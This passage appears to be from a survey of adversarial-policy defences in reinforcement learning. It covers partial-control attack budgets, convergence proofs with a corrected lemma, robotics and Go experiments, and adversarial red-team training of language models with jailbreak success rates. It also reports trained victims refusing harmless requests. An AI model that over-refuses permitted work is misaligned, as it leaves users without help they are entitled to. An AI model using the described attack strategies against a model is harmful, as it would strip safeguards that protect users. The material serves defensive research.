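The convergence results so far assume that the attacker controls the opposing agent in every round. Liu and colleagues extended them to an attacker with only partial control and then measured how well the trained victims resisted new attackers.

### The attack budget

An attacker who hijacks another agent, such as a drone, may not have full control of it. Liu and colleagues describe partial control with an attack budget ε, which is a probability. In each round, the opposing agent follows the attacker's policy y with probability ε and its normal policy ŷ otherwise. The victim's loss and exploitability become

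f_ε(x, y) = f(x, (1 − ε)ŷ + εy)

Φ_ε(x) = max over y of f_ε(x, y).

At ε = 1 the attacker has the full control that Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers, and at ε = 0 there is no attack. (In earlier sections ε stood for the permitted error, which is δ here.) The model extends a 2019 model by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, in which the attacker sometimes replaces the victim's own action.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies normally shows heads 75% of the time, so ŷ = 0.5. With a budget of ε = 0.2, the attacker can move the opponent's chance of heads only between 60% and 80%. Heads stays more likely than tails, so the most robust victim always shows tails and wins at least 0.2 per round on average. Once ε exceeds 1/3, the attacker can make tails more likely than heads, so the most robust victim chooses heads or tails with equal probability and wins nothing on average.

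The budget limits the damage an attacker can do. If each round's payment lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed victim, no attacker can change the expected total by more than

2ε/(1 − γ)².

This bound is very loose when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, the total cannot exceed 100, but the bound for ε = 0.3 is 6,000. Once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 here, the bound is no lower than the maximum possible total and so adds no information.

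A simple argument gives a tighter bound. Imagine playing the game twice with the same random numbers, once with the attacker and once without. The two runs are identical until the attacker first gets control, and from then on they differ by at most 1 per round. The expected damage is therefore at most

ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

The attacker can do exactly this much damage in a game where the opposing agent has a harmful action that it normally never takes, and taking it once lowers the victim's reward by 1 in that round and every later one. The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99.

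| Attack budget ε | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 6,000 | 98 |

Liu and colleagues infer from their bound that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do serious damage. The budget required depends on the length of the game. At γ = 0.99, controlling one round in a hundred can be enough to do half the maximum damage.

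A smaller budget can also make an attack harder to notice. The blocker that lay on the ground in the robot experiment would look odd to anyone watching. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between two legged robots, Liu and colleagues compared two attackers that won equally often. The attacker with a budget of 0.2 changed the states the victim encountered much less than the one with full control did.

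### Partial control as an ordinary Markov game

The convergence proof for Markov games relies on gradient dominance, and it is not obvious that this property survives when the attacker has only partial control. Liu and colleagues show that it does by changing the game. In their modified game the attacker always has control, but the payments and transition probabilities are averages:

r_ε(s, a, b) = ε r(s, a, b) + (1 − ε) Σ ŷ(b′ | s) r(s, a, b′)

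P_ε(s′ | s, a, b) = ε P(s′ | s, a, b) + (1 − ε) Σ ŷ(b′ | s) P(s′ | s, a, b′).

Both sums are over the opposing agent's actions b′. The attacker's picking b in the modified game leads to the same expected payoff and next-state probabilities as its picking b in the original game and getting control with probability ε. Every pair of policies therefore has the loss f_ε(x, y) in the modified game and visits each state as often as before.

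The modified game is an ordinary zero-sum Markov game, so gradient dominance holds for both players and Shapley's theorem applies. In the matching pennies example, with ŷ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the loss xy becomes 0.2xy + 0.4x. This is also a matrix game, and tails is the victim's better choice whatever the attacker does.

The mismatch coefficient now refers to the modified game. It is still infinite if best responses visit states in which play never starts, so partial control does not extend the theorem to games like Go. The normal policy ŷ is also part of the modified game, so if the opposing agent's owner retrains ŷ after the victim's training ends, the guarantee no longer applies to the game the victim is playing.

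### The two algorithms

Liu and colleagues analyse two training algorithms that use the loss f_ε. In the first, a best-response oracle supplies the worst attacker before each of the victim's gradient steps. The second is simultaneous GDA with a much smaller step size for the victim than for the attacker. With constant step sizes, both return one of the victim policies from the run, chosen uniformly at random.

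The convergence guarantee is Theorem 5.3 of the paper. It assumes tabular policies and exact gradients, and holds for every budget ε between 0 and 1. After T iterations,

(1/T) Σ Φ_ε(x_t) ≤ min over x of Φ_ε(x) + δ.

Without an oracle, the victim's step size is of order δ⁸ and the attacker's is of order δ⁴. T is polynomial in 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), the mismatch coefficient and the numbers of states and actions. The proof applies the general theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues to the modified game, which requires about δ^−10 iterations when gradients are exact. With an oracle, the step size is of order δ and T is of order 1/δ² (Theorem 5.3).

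Liu and colleagues say, without proof, that the result also extends to gradients estimated from play and, with regularisation, to the final policy. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, describing it as the first provably efficient defence against adversarial policies. *PATROL* makes a similar claim for another game-theoretic method, which covers two-player competitive games.

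### An error in the oracle rate

The published proof does not support the 1/δ² rate. The proof starts from a result of Jin and colleagues about the smoothed exploitability Φ̃:

average of |∇Φ̃(x_t)|² ≤ K/√T,

where K depends on the game. To turn a small gradient into low exploitability, Liu and colleagues then use their Lemma D.3, which states that for some constant c

Φ_ε(x) − min Φ_ε ≤ c |∇Φ̃(x)|².

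They attribute this to Lemma 12 of Daskalakis and colleagues, but the gradient is not squared there:

Φ(x) − min Φ ≤ c |∇Φ̃(x)|.

The squared version fails even in matching pennies with full control. At x = 0.01, the victim's exploitability is 0.01 above the minimum and the squared gradient of Φ̃ is 0.02² = 0.0004, so c would have to be at least 25. The required c grows without bound as the victim's policy approaches the fair coin, so no constant works for every x.

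With the correct lemma, an error of δ requires a gradient of order δ, so K/√T must be of order δ². This makes T of order 1/δ⁴ and the step size of order δ². Daskalakis and colleagues mention the same rate for a victim that always faces a best response. At this rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as many iterations, not four. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the correction raises the number of iterations from ten thousand to a hundred million.

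The correction affects only the speed of convergence. The victim's average exploitability still approaches the minimum, and the oracle version still has a better rate than the version without an oracle, whose proof doesn't use the faulty lemma. The 1/δ² rate may still hold in Markov games, but it would need a different proof. It does hold in matrix games, where Φ is convex and the standard analysis of subgradient steps applies. Neither rate predicts training times in practice, because the proof's bound on K contains a factor of (1 − γ)^−7. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10^14, and the number of iterations grows with its square.

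### Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms in Kuhn poker. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because players see only their own cards and the policies were small neural networks. They compared the oracle with equal-speed training and with several larger timescale ratios, using two standard policy gradient methods and averaging over five random seeds. With the oracle, the victim's exploitability fell fastest, reached the lowest level and varied least. Training with a large enough ratio came close to the oracle and did better than equal-speed training. A search of the game tree finds the worst attacker exactly, so these results do not depend on how well an attacker trained.

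No such search is possible in RoboSumo, where each robot observes the positions and velocities of its joints, the contact forces on them and the positions of its opponent's joints. Liu and colleagues trained victims there with PPO for 30 million time steps, using two-timescale training, equal-speed adversarial training, self-play or fictitious play. They then froze each victim and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million steps. They scored each attacker by its win rate plus half its tie rate. At budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, attackers scored lowest against the victim from two-timescale training.

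During training, the two-timescale victim's score settled quickly, while the equal-speed victim's score kept swinging and its gradients stayed larger. The plotted scores come from a single run, because averaging several runs could hide the swings. They illustrate cycling in a complex game but do not show how often it happens.

The attack was a fairly demanding test, because the new attackers trained for two thirds as many steps as the victims. By comparison, attackers beat the defended Go programs with less than 5% of the victim's training compute. The scores are still only lower bounds on exploitability, as in Go. The experiment tested the final policy of each run, whereas the theorem applies to one drawn at random.

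### What "most robust" means

Liu and colleagues describe their algorithms as converging to the most robust victim policy, meaning the one with the lowest worst-case loss against attackers with budget ε when the opposing agent's normal policy is ŷ. The worst case covers attackers that remember earlier rounds, because a frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, and memory does not improve the best achievable result in a single-player problem of this kind. It does not cover attacks on the victim's sensors.

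The most robust policy may still do badly. In Kuhn poker, the player who acts first loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average even with perfect play. In the game where one harmful action ruins every later round, the victim can do nothing to prevent it, so all victims are equally robust. At γ = 0.99, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 does half the maximum damage to each of them.

The model also assumes that chance decides control separately in each round. A hijacker might instead take over for three whole episodes out of ten. The guarantee for ε = 0.3 does not cover this hijacker, even though it also controls 30% of the rounds. Suppose the opposing agent can hurt the victim only by taking ten harmful actions in a row. Under the model, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 controls any particular ten rounds with probability 0.3^10, or about six in a million, while the hijacker can hurt the victim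 in all three of the episodes it controls.

### A wrongly guessed budget

A developer has to choose the attacker's budget before training and may not know how much control a future attacker will have. Liu and colleagues tested RoboSumo victims against attackers with budgets other than the one used in training. The table shows the attackers' scores; lower scores are better for the victim.

| Budget in the victim's training | Attacker's budget 0.3 | Attacker's budget 0.7 | Attacker's budget 1 |
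|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Every defended victim did better than the undefended one, even when the developer had guessed the attacker's budget wrong. Guessing too low did more harm than guessing too high. Against an attacker with full control, the victim trained for a budget of 0.3 conceded 0.21 more than the victim trained for 1. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.3, the victim trained for 1 conceded only 0.06 more than the one trained for 0.3. Training for 0.7 was never more than 0.03 worse than training for the correct budget, although the table has no error bars and differences this small may be noise.

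In the paper's listed matches, both robots have the same body, so an equilibrium victim should hold any attacker to a score of about 0.5. The victim trained for full control held the attacker it faced to about that score.

In theory, it is also safer to overestimate the attacker's budget than to underestimate it. An attacker with a large budget can imitate one with a smaller budget by sometimes following the normal policy, so Φ_ε(x) never falls as ε rises. A victim trained for a budget of 0.7 is therefore at least as safe against an attacker with a budget of 0.3 as against one with 0.7, although another victim might do better against the weaker attacker. Training for too small a budget can fail completely: in the matching pennies example, the victim trained for 0.2 always shows tails and loses every round to an attacker with full control. A victim trained for full control shows heads or tails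 with equal probability, and gives up only 0.2 per round if the attacker's budget is 0.2.

Results for other kinds of attack are mixed. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), where the attacker corrupts the learner's rewards, training against an attacker with a budget of 1 also gave robustness against budgets of 3 and 5. But a stronger attack during training is not always better. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides parts of what cooperating agents observe and disturbs their actions. Intermediate masking worked best, because mild masking improved robustness little and severe masking kept the agents from learning good policies. Disturbing actions too often also harmed training, and the best results came from attacking an average of one agent at a time.

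Limiting how much an attacker can destroy may help the attacker for part of training, although in principle it can only help the defender. In *Shielded Analysis* (2026), an attacker could wait, spread or destroy on each of five computers. Once an attacker with a limit on destroying had used up its allowance, half of its exploratory actions were attempts to spread, up from a third. For more than half of training, the defender did worse against this attacker than against an unlimited one, but it ended up doing better, scoring 0.539 against the limited attacker and 0.475 against the unlimited one.

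### Several attackers

When one attacker controls several agents, Liu and colleagues treat them as a single player with a joint policy. The game remains zero-sum, but the attacker's action set grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

They leave the case of several independent attackers, each with its own interests, to future work. The game is then generally not zero-sum, so the convergence theory does not apply. Training against a joint attacker would still protect the victim, because a joint attacker can copy anything independent attackers do. But the victim may be too cautious, since independent attackers may interfere with each other.

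The number of compromised agents can matter more than the strength of each attack. In the simulated robot tasks of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety violations rose more when the number of compromised agents went from one to three than when the perturbations grew slightly. An attacker can also choose which agents to take over. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this with up to 144 agents, half of them compromised, and with budgets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Careful selection generally did more damage than the alternatives, even with partial control. A guarantee that assumes one particular agent is compromised does not cover an attacker who can choose.

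Other provable defences have similar limits. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack for settings with more than two parties. It reports that *PATROL* is effective against the attack when one victim faces one attacker in a zero-sum game and the defender knows the attacker's agent beforehand.

### The price in ordinary performance

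A developer also needs to know how the robust victim performs when nobody attacks it. Liu and colleagues give no scores for their robust victims against the normal opponent.

Some loss of performance can be unavoidable. If the opponent in matching pennies normally shows heads 75% of the time, a victim that always shows tails wins an average of 0.5 per round. Showing heads or tails with equal probability is the best protection against an attacker with full control, but it wins nothing on average.

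With a small budget, the loss is also small. Let x_ε be the most robust victim for budget ε, and x₀ the victim that does best against the normal opponent. Then

f(x_ε, ŷ) ≤ Φ_ε(x_ε) ≤ Φ_ε(x₀).

The left-hand inequality holds because the attacker could follow ŷ, and the other holds because x_ε has the lowest exploitability. The loss from robustness is therefore at most the damage that an attacker with budget ε could do to x₀. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this damage is at most 9 out of a possible 100.

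*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between performance without attacks and robustness to them on four simulated walking and running tasks. The attacker slightly alters what the victim observes instead of controlling an opponent. The table shows average returns, where higher is better, and the results under attack are the worst across six kinds of attack.

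| Task | Standard training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Standard training, worst attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the worst results but reduced the ordinary return by between a third and nearly three quarters. This loss is avoidable in the theoretical setting of Li, Lv and colleagues, where the attacker may make only changes that leave the optimal action the same, so a single policy is best both with and without an attack. They attribute the lower returns to the training process. The strongest attacker creates additional stationary points, where policies are robust but earn little, and gradient training gets stuck there.

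Gradient dominance rules out bad stationary points in tabular Markov games, but it may not hold when an attacker alters observations, because the attacker can make two states look the same. To avoid these points, Li, Lv and colleagues moderate the attacker's strength during training. The resulting method, BARPO, consistently outperformed their ordinary adversarial training.

### Adapting to the attacker

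Preparing for the worst attack can lower a victim's performance when the actual attacks are weak or rare. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a victim that adapts after deployment to attacks that alter its observations. The victim keeps several policies, draws one at random for each episode, and gradually becomes more likely to draw those that have earned high rewards.

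During training, the method adds one policy at a time. It looks for an attacker and a new policy such that the new policy beats every existing one against that attacker by as much as possible. After deployment, the victim's average reward approaches that of the best policy in its collection. With K policies, T episodes of H steps each and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the expected average shortfall is at most

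2H √(K log K / T).

For five policies, this bound falls to 5% of the maximum reward after about 13,000 episodes, but in the experiments the victim found its best policy within 800 episodes.

The adaptive victim with five policies earned a reward of 6,319 on Walker2d without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest attack. The best results among three earlier defences were 4,178 without an attack and 2,722 under the strongest one. Gains were smaller in the other environments. On HalfCheetah under the strongest attack, the adaptive victim earned 4,411 and the best earlier defence earned 4,269, a difference well within the variation between episodes. The adaptive victim also earned more on average than the earlier defences when the attacker switched on and off.

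A small collection of policies is not always enough. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any collection of fewer than 2^H policies falls at least 1/4 short of the best possible response to some attacker. At H = 20, 2^H is more than a million. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee efficient adaptation when it is compared with all possible policies instead of a fixed collection. In their experiments, three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences, but training took about twice as long. Adaptation also requires the victim to keep playing while it learns which policy works, so it is a poor choice where a single failure would be serious.

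## Adversarial training with large neural networks

Developers of neural-network policies rarely slow the victim's learning in the way the theorems require. Most train the two networks in turns, freezing one while the other trains. They keep training stable by other means, such as weakening the attacker, computing its attacks from the victim's own estimates, or training it against several victims at once.

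### Taking turns in control tasks

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, trains a simulated robot against an attacker that pushes it. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), introduced in 2021, the attacker slightly alters what the agent observes. Both methods alternate between training the agent's network and the attacker's, holding the other fixed.

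Players that train in alternating blocks of steps still cycle. In matching pennies, neither player's gradient depends on its own position, so a block of m steps of size η has the same effect as one step of size mη. If mη is below 2, then away from the edges the pair stays on a closed orbit, as it does with alternating single steps. With η = 0.1, blocks of more than 20 steps drive both players to the edges, where they jump between always heads and always tails.

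Control tasks can also fail in a way that matching pennies can't. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed this in 2020 for RARL in linear-quadratic systems, and a one-dimensional example gives the idea. Let s be the system's distance from its target. In each round s becomes (c + l)s, where the victim chooses c and the attacker chooses l. The victim loses s², and the attacker pays 10(ls)² for its push. Starting from s = 1, the victim's total loss is

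(1 − 10l²) / (1 − (c + l)²), as long as c + l is between −1 and 1.

If c = 0.5, the worst attacker (l ≈ 0.08) raises this loss only from 1.33 to 1.41. If c = 0.8, the system still returns to its target when there is no attacker, but the loss grows without limit as l approaches 0.2, so this victim's exploitability is infinite. An attacker that climbs its gradient from l = 0 moves l directly toward 0.2, and a faster attacker gets there sooner.

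Zhang, Hu and Başar found that alternating training can produce a victim that loses control of the system if the initial victim is like the one at c = 0.8. If the initial victim already withstands the worst attacker, their double-loop method, in which the attacker finds a best response before each victim step, converges to the optimal policy. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues assumes that payoffs are bounded and that the game may end in any round, which rules out infinite losses.

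This may explain a complaint that seems to contradict the theory. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write that RARL's attacker can converge faster than the victim, which makes its pushes too aggressive and training unstable. The forces in their experiments are bounded, but even a bounded force may topple a pendulum whatever the victim does, and the victim then learns almost nothing about which actions are better.

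### Limiting or replacing the attacker

In Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, the attacker maximises the ratio of the victim's cost to the total squared force instead of the cost alone. If the cost comes entirely from the pushes and grows with their square, doubling every push leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attacker can raise it only by timing its pushes better. Both networks update at every time step with the same learning rate.

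On a double pendulum under a constant force of 4 units, the CoDRA victim fell in 8% of episodes, while victims from the main comparison methods, including RARL, fell in 54% to 100%. On an easier single pendulum, RARL did slightly better than CoDRA. On the double pendulum with test forces up to 2, even training against random pushes produced a better victim than training against RARL's attacker. All these tests used constant forces or altered masses, so they measure robustness to unfamiliar conditions. The victims' exploitability is unknown because nobody trained a new attacker against the finished victims.

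*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the attack's strength to the situation. A robot crossing a narrow bridge can tolerate much less interference than one in an open field, so a fixed strength is too high on the bridge or too low in the field. Under the paper's rule, the victim must still be able to earn the best return possible under the strongest available attack, plus a fraction α of the gap between that return and the best return without an attack. If these returns are 20 and 100 and α = 0.6, the victim must still be able to earn 68.

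On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, victims trained at one fixed attack strength were robust only near that strength. A victim trained with α = 0.6 did better across the whole range of strengths, and also without an attack. Schott and colleagues describe this as a two-timescale process, but the slow part is a trailing copy of the victim, and they aim the attack at that copy. The attacker therefore lags behind the victim, whereas in the theory it is ahead. They tested with gradient-based attacks and did not train new attackers.

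Two other methods remove the second learner. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, compute the attack from the victim's own estimate of future reward. If V(s, s̃) is the return the victim expects when the true state is s and it observes s̃, one version of their attacker shows it s̃ with probability proportional to

p(s̃ | s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/τ),

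where p is a uniform distribution over the permitted observations. This is a smoothed best response like that of Leslie and Collins, with temperature τ, and it changes gradually as the victim learns. It is only as good as the victim's estimates.

Nakanishi and colleagues compared this approach with alternating training and tested both against several kinds of attack, including newly trained attackers. On HalfCheetah, the worst return was 1,823 for alternating training and 4,647 for the better of their two versions, which used a sixth as much simulated experience. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two methods were almost equal. They suggest that alternating training does worse because the two learners are hard to balance, although they did not test this explanation separately.

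*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduces Advis, a method that reuses episodes the victim has already played. For each action in an episode, Advis computes how likely the action would have been under a worst-case change to the observations, and divides this by its original probability. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight in the estimated return, so episodes that an attack would make more likely count for more. The weights can become useless over long episodes. If every ratio is 0.9, for example, the weight falls to about 0.005 after 50 steps. Advis therefore uses short stretches of play and increases the size of the attack gradually.

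### How much the test attacker matters

Andam and colleagues also tested existing defences by training 2,328 attackers against each victim, using three attack methods with many different settings. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200 attackers. The table shows average returns on three simulated robots, without an attack and under the most damaging attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
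|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| Penalty for reacting to small changes in observations | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

In Andam and colleagues' tests, ATLA's victim lost 94% of its return on HalfCheetah. Nakanishi and colleagues' ATLA victim still earned a return of 3,504 on the same task in the worst case, but they had trained it for five times as long and added the penalty from the table's second row, which Andam and colleagues deliberately left out. So part of the robustness that researchers credited to alternating training may have come from the penalty.

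The most damaging attacker settings usually differed from one defence to another. An attacker tuned against an old defence may therefore fail against a new one only because its settings are wrong. The same problem can arise during training when a developer keeps one set of attacker settings for the whole run.

### Repeated rounds in Go

Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds of attack and defence eventually produce a robust Go policy. As described earlier, nine rounds did not. Another defence, a different network architecture, also lost to newly trained attackers. Most of the successful attacks were variants of one family, in which the attacker exploits a ring-shaped group of stones. (Go researchers call them "cyclic" attacks because of the ring, which has nothing to do with cycling in training.)

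Nine rounds are few compared with the thousands of victim steps in the theory, and each round is long, so the training resembles a short sequence of approximate best responses more than GDA with a slow victim. Its failure is therefore not evidence against timescale separation, though it is evidence that patching each attack as it is discovered will not soon eliminate them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defences need to generalise better from the attacks they have seen, and that training needs more varied attacks.

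### Language models at equilibrium

A language model is a neural network that writes text in reply to a prompt. In adversarial safety training, the attacker writes prompts meant to make the victim reply harmfully, while the victim has to reply safely and still help with harmless requests. Another model usually judges the replies and supplies the rewards.

Two groups proved that a victim at equilibrium replies safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the exchange as a zero-sum game in which the judge scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1, and assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium the victim's average score is then at least 0, because otherwise the victim could do better by always refusing. No prompt can have an expected score below that average, because otherwise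 the attacker would switch to it. The expected score is therefore at least 0 for every possible prompt.

This guarantee applies to average scores. If the value of the game is 0, a victim could reply to some prompt with a score of 1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%, and the theorem would still hold, provided the attacker never sends that prompt at equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the victim replies as well as it can to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. Every reply it might give then scores at least as well as a refusal. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker, so a victim that replies optimally to every prompt is safe however it was trained.

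Both theorems assume that training has reached the equilibrium, and neither shows that it will. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so a harmful reply that the judge scores as harmless satisfies the theorem.

There is some reason to expect less cycling here than in matching pennies, because the victim sees the prompt before it replies. Let y(u) be the probability that the attacker sends prompt u, x(a | u) the probability that the victim gives reply a, and ℓ(u, a) the resulting loss. For a single exchange,

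f(x, y) = Σ y(u) Σ x(a | u) ℓ(u, a), so ∂f/∂x(a | u) = y(u) · ℓ(u, a).

The first sum is over prompts and the second over replies. The attacker affects how fast the victim learns about a prompt, but not in which direction. If the victim's policy is a table and its gradients are exact, its loss on each prompt never rises, so its exploitability never rises either, at any timescale ratio. But the victim learns nothing about a prompt u if y(u) is zero. This is an extreme case of the coverage problem that the mismatch coefficient measures.

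Cycling can return with neural networks, because training the victim on one prompt may undo what it has learned about another. It can also return when the right reply depends on something the victim can't see. In MAGIC, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the victim's reward for refusing depends on the original request. If the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests into the same prompt, the victim has to guess whether the original was harmful, as in matching pennies.

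### Four training designs

Liu, Jiang and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. Besides Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, two recent systems are AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*) and OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Neither AdvGRPO nor GPT-Red has a convergence theorem or a safety theorem.

| System | Who updates, and when | Behaviour during training | Main robustness tests |
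|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu, Jiang and colleagues) | One network plays both roles and learns from both together | The victim starts behind and steadily improves | Fixed prompts and three outside attack methods |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Two networks; each trains for a block of steps while the other is frozen | The attacker improves early, then both level off | Fixed prompts and several outside attack methods |
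| AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Two networks; they swap every 10 steps | Rewards fluctuate, then settle after about 500 steps | Fixed prompts |
| GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | One attacker and several victims train at the same time | The attacker's success dips each time the victim learns to resist a strategy | Held-out attacks and the trained attacker |

None of the four studies reported lasting cycles. The dips in GPT-Red's success could be part of a cycle, but the victim's score on separate tests rose almost without interruption over the same period.

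When both roles share one network, as in Self-RedTeam, their updates can cancel. If a single number θ set both players' bias in matching pennies, the victim's update would be −ηθ and the attacker's +ηθ, so θ would never change. A language model can avoid this because it receives different instructions in each role, but the two roles' updates can still conflict because they change the same weights. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found it critical to rescale the rewards separately for each role. For a model with 14 billion parameters, training cut the success rate of an outside attack that repeatedly refines its prompt from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

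MAGIC's results also depend heavily on the test. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, training reduced attack success against a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 2.3%. Under five outside attack methods that search for weaknesses, success ranged from 11% to 55%, compared with 44% to 75% before training. Even these figures are lower bounds on the success rate of the strongest attack. For example, the method with 11% did worse than sending the harmful requests unaltered, which worked 13% of the time.

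AdvGRPO and MAGIC both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The learner produces several outputs for the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It learns nothing from a group in which every output gets the same reward. If the victim gives eight pass-or-fail replies per prompt, 99% of groups contain both outcomes when it fails half the time, but only 8% do when it fails 1% of the time. A victim that faces a weak attacker therefore soon gets few useful examples.

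Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this when both networks started without adversarial training. The victim dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so they now train the attacker on its own first. They note that earlier work on the AdvGame system found GRPO unstable for this kind of training, whereas all the variants they tried themselves were stable.

Unlike the other attackers, GPT-Red's can try out drafts on the current victim and revise them before it submits an attack, and only the final version counts. This is another way to make the attacker fast, because it searches for a good response within each episode while the victim stays fixed. Wallace and colleagues compared trained attackers with frozen ones, some of which could also try out drafts, and found that the trained attackers produced the most robust victims.

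OpenAI used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate training prompts for a separate model, GPT-5.6. In a later exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this resembles testing the defended Go program against its old attacker. Results for earlier models are more informative. OpenAI had trained its models since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but GPT-Red, which had trained against several of these finished models, still found working attacks against all of them up to GPT-5.5. A comparable test of GPT-5.6 would require training a new attacker against it. That could take a lot of computing power, since training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a production model.

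### Weak or narrow attackers

If these victims stay exploitable without visible cycling, the attackers may be the problem. An attacker may be too weak to find the victim's worst flaw, or may keep using one kind of attack and leave the rest of the victim's policy untested. Making the attacker learn faster doesn't necessarily help, as in the earlier examples where attackers got stuck on a flat region or a lower peak.

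Attackers often narrow their range of strategies during training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen victim used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker narrow its strategies even though the victim kept learning, and two techniques for varying the attacker's wording did not restore a variety of strategies. Wallace and colleagues often saw the same narrowing when the attacker trained against a single victim. With several victims, each robust to different attacks, the attacker had to find out what worked against each one.

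AdvGRPO provides the clearest evidence that a stronger attacker produces a better victim. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced attack success on all four sets of test prompts. By contrast, MAGIC reports that attacks on the victim succeeded more often after full training than after training with a frozen or less prepared attacker. The next table also shows how often each victim complied with harmless requests that look harmful. All its figures are based on prompts from WildJailbreak, but the studies used different judges and models, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

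| Study | Training | Attack success | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Smaller attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Larger attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Attacker without special preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% |
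| Wen and colleagues | Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Self-play | 37.2% | 96.9% |

Within each study, victims with lower attack success also refused more harmless requests, apart from the victim trained without an attacker. The larger attacker in AdvGRPO may therefore have produced a more capable victim, or just a more cautious one. The same doubt applies to MAGIC's apparently better results with weaker attackers. A fair comparison would first adjust the victims to refuse equally many harmless requests, then measure attack success.

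AdvGRPO's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give more direct evidence about which of the two explanations is right. Alternating between the networks after every step instead of every ten raised attack success on WildJailbreak only from 21.8% to 22.9%. Starting with an untrained attacker raised it to 32.1%, with little change in refusals on a different set of harmless requests. This suggests that the attacker's initial skill mattered more than the schedule. But each variant was run only three times, and results with the untrained attacker varied widely (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points). Changing the schedule also left the networks' relative speed unchanged, so the experiment did not test timescale separation.

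The explanations are hard to tell apart because a lagging attacker is also weak at that moment, and slowing the victim gives the attacker time to become stronger. The following experiments should still give different results under each explanation.

| Experiment | Expected result if cycling is the problem | Expected result if the attacker is weak or narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the victim and keep training the same attacker | It soon does as well as newly trained attackers | It stays behind attackers with a new start, a larger network or more varied strategies |
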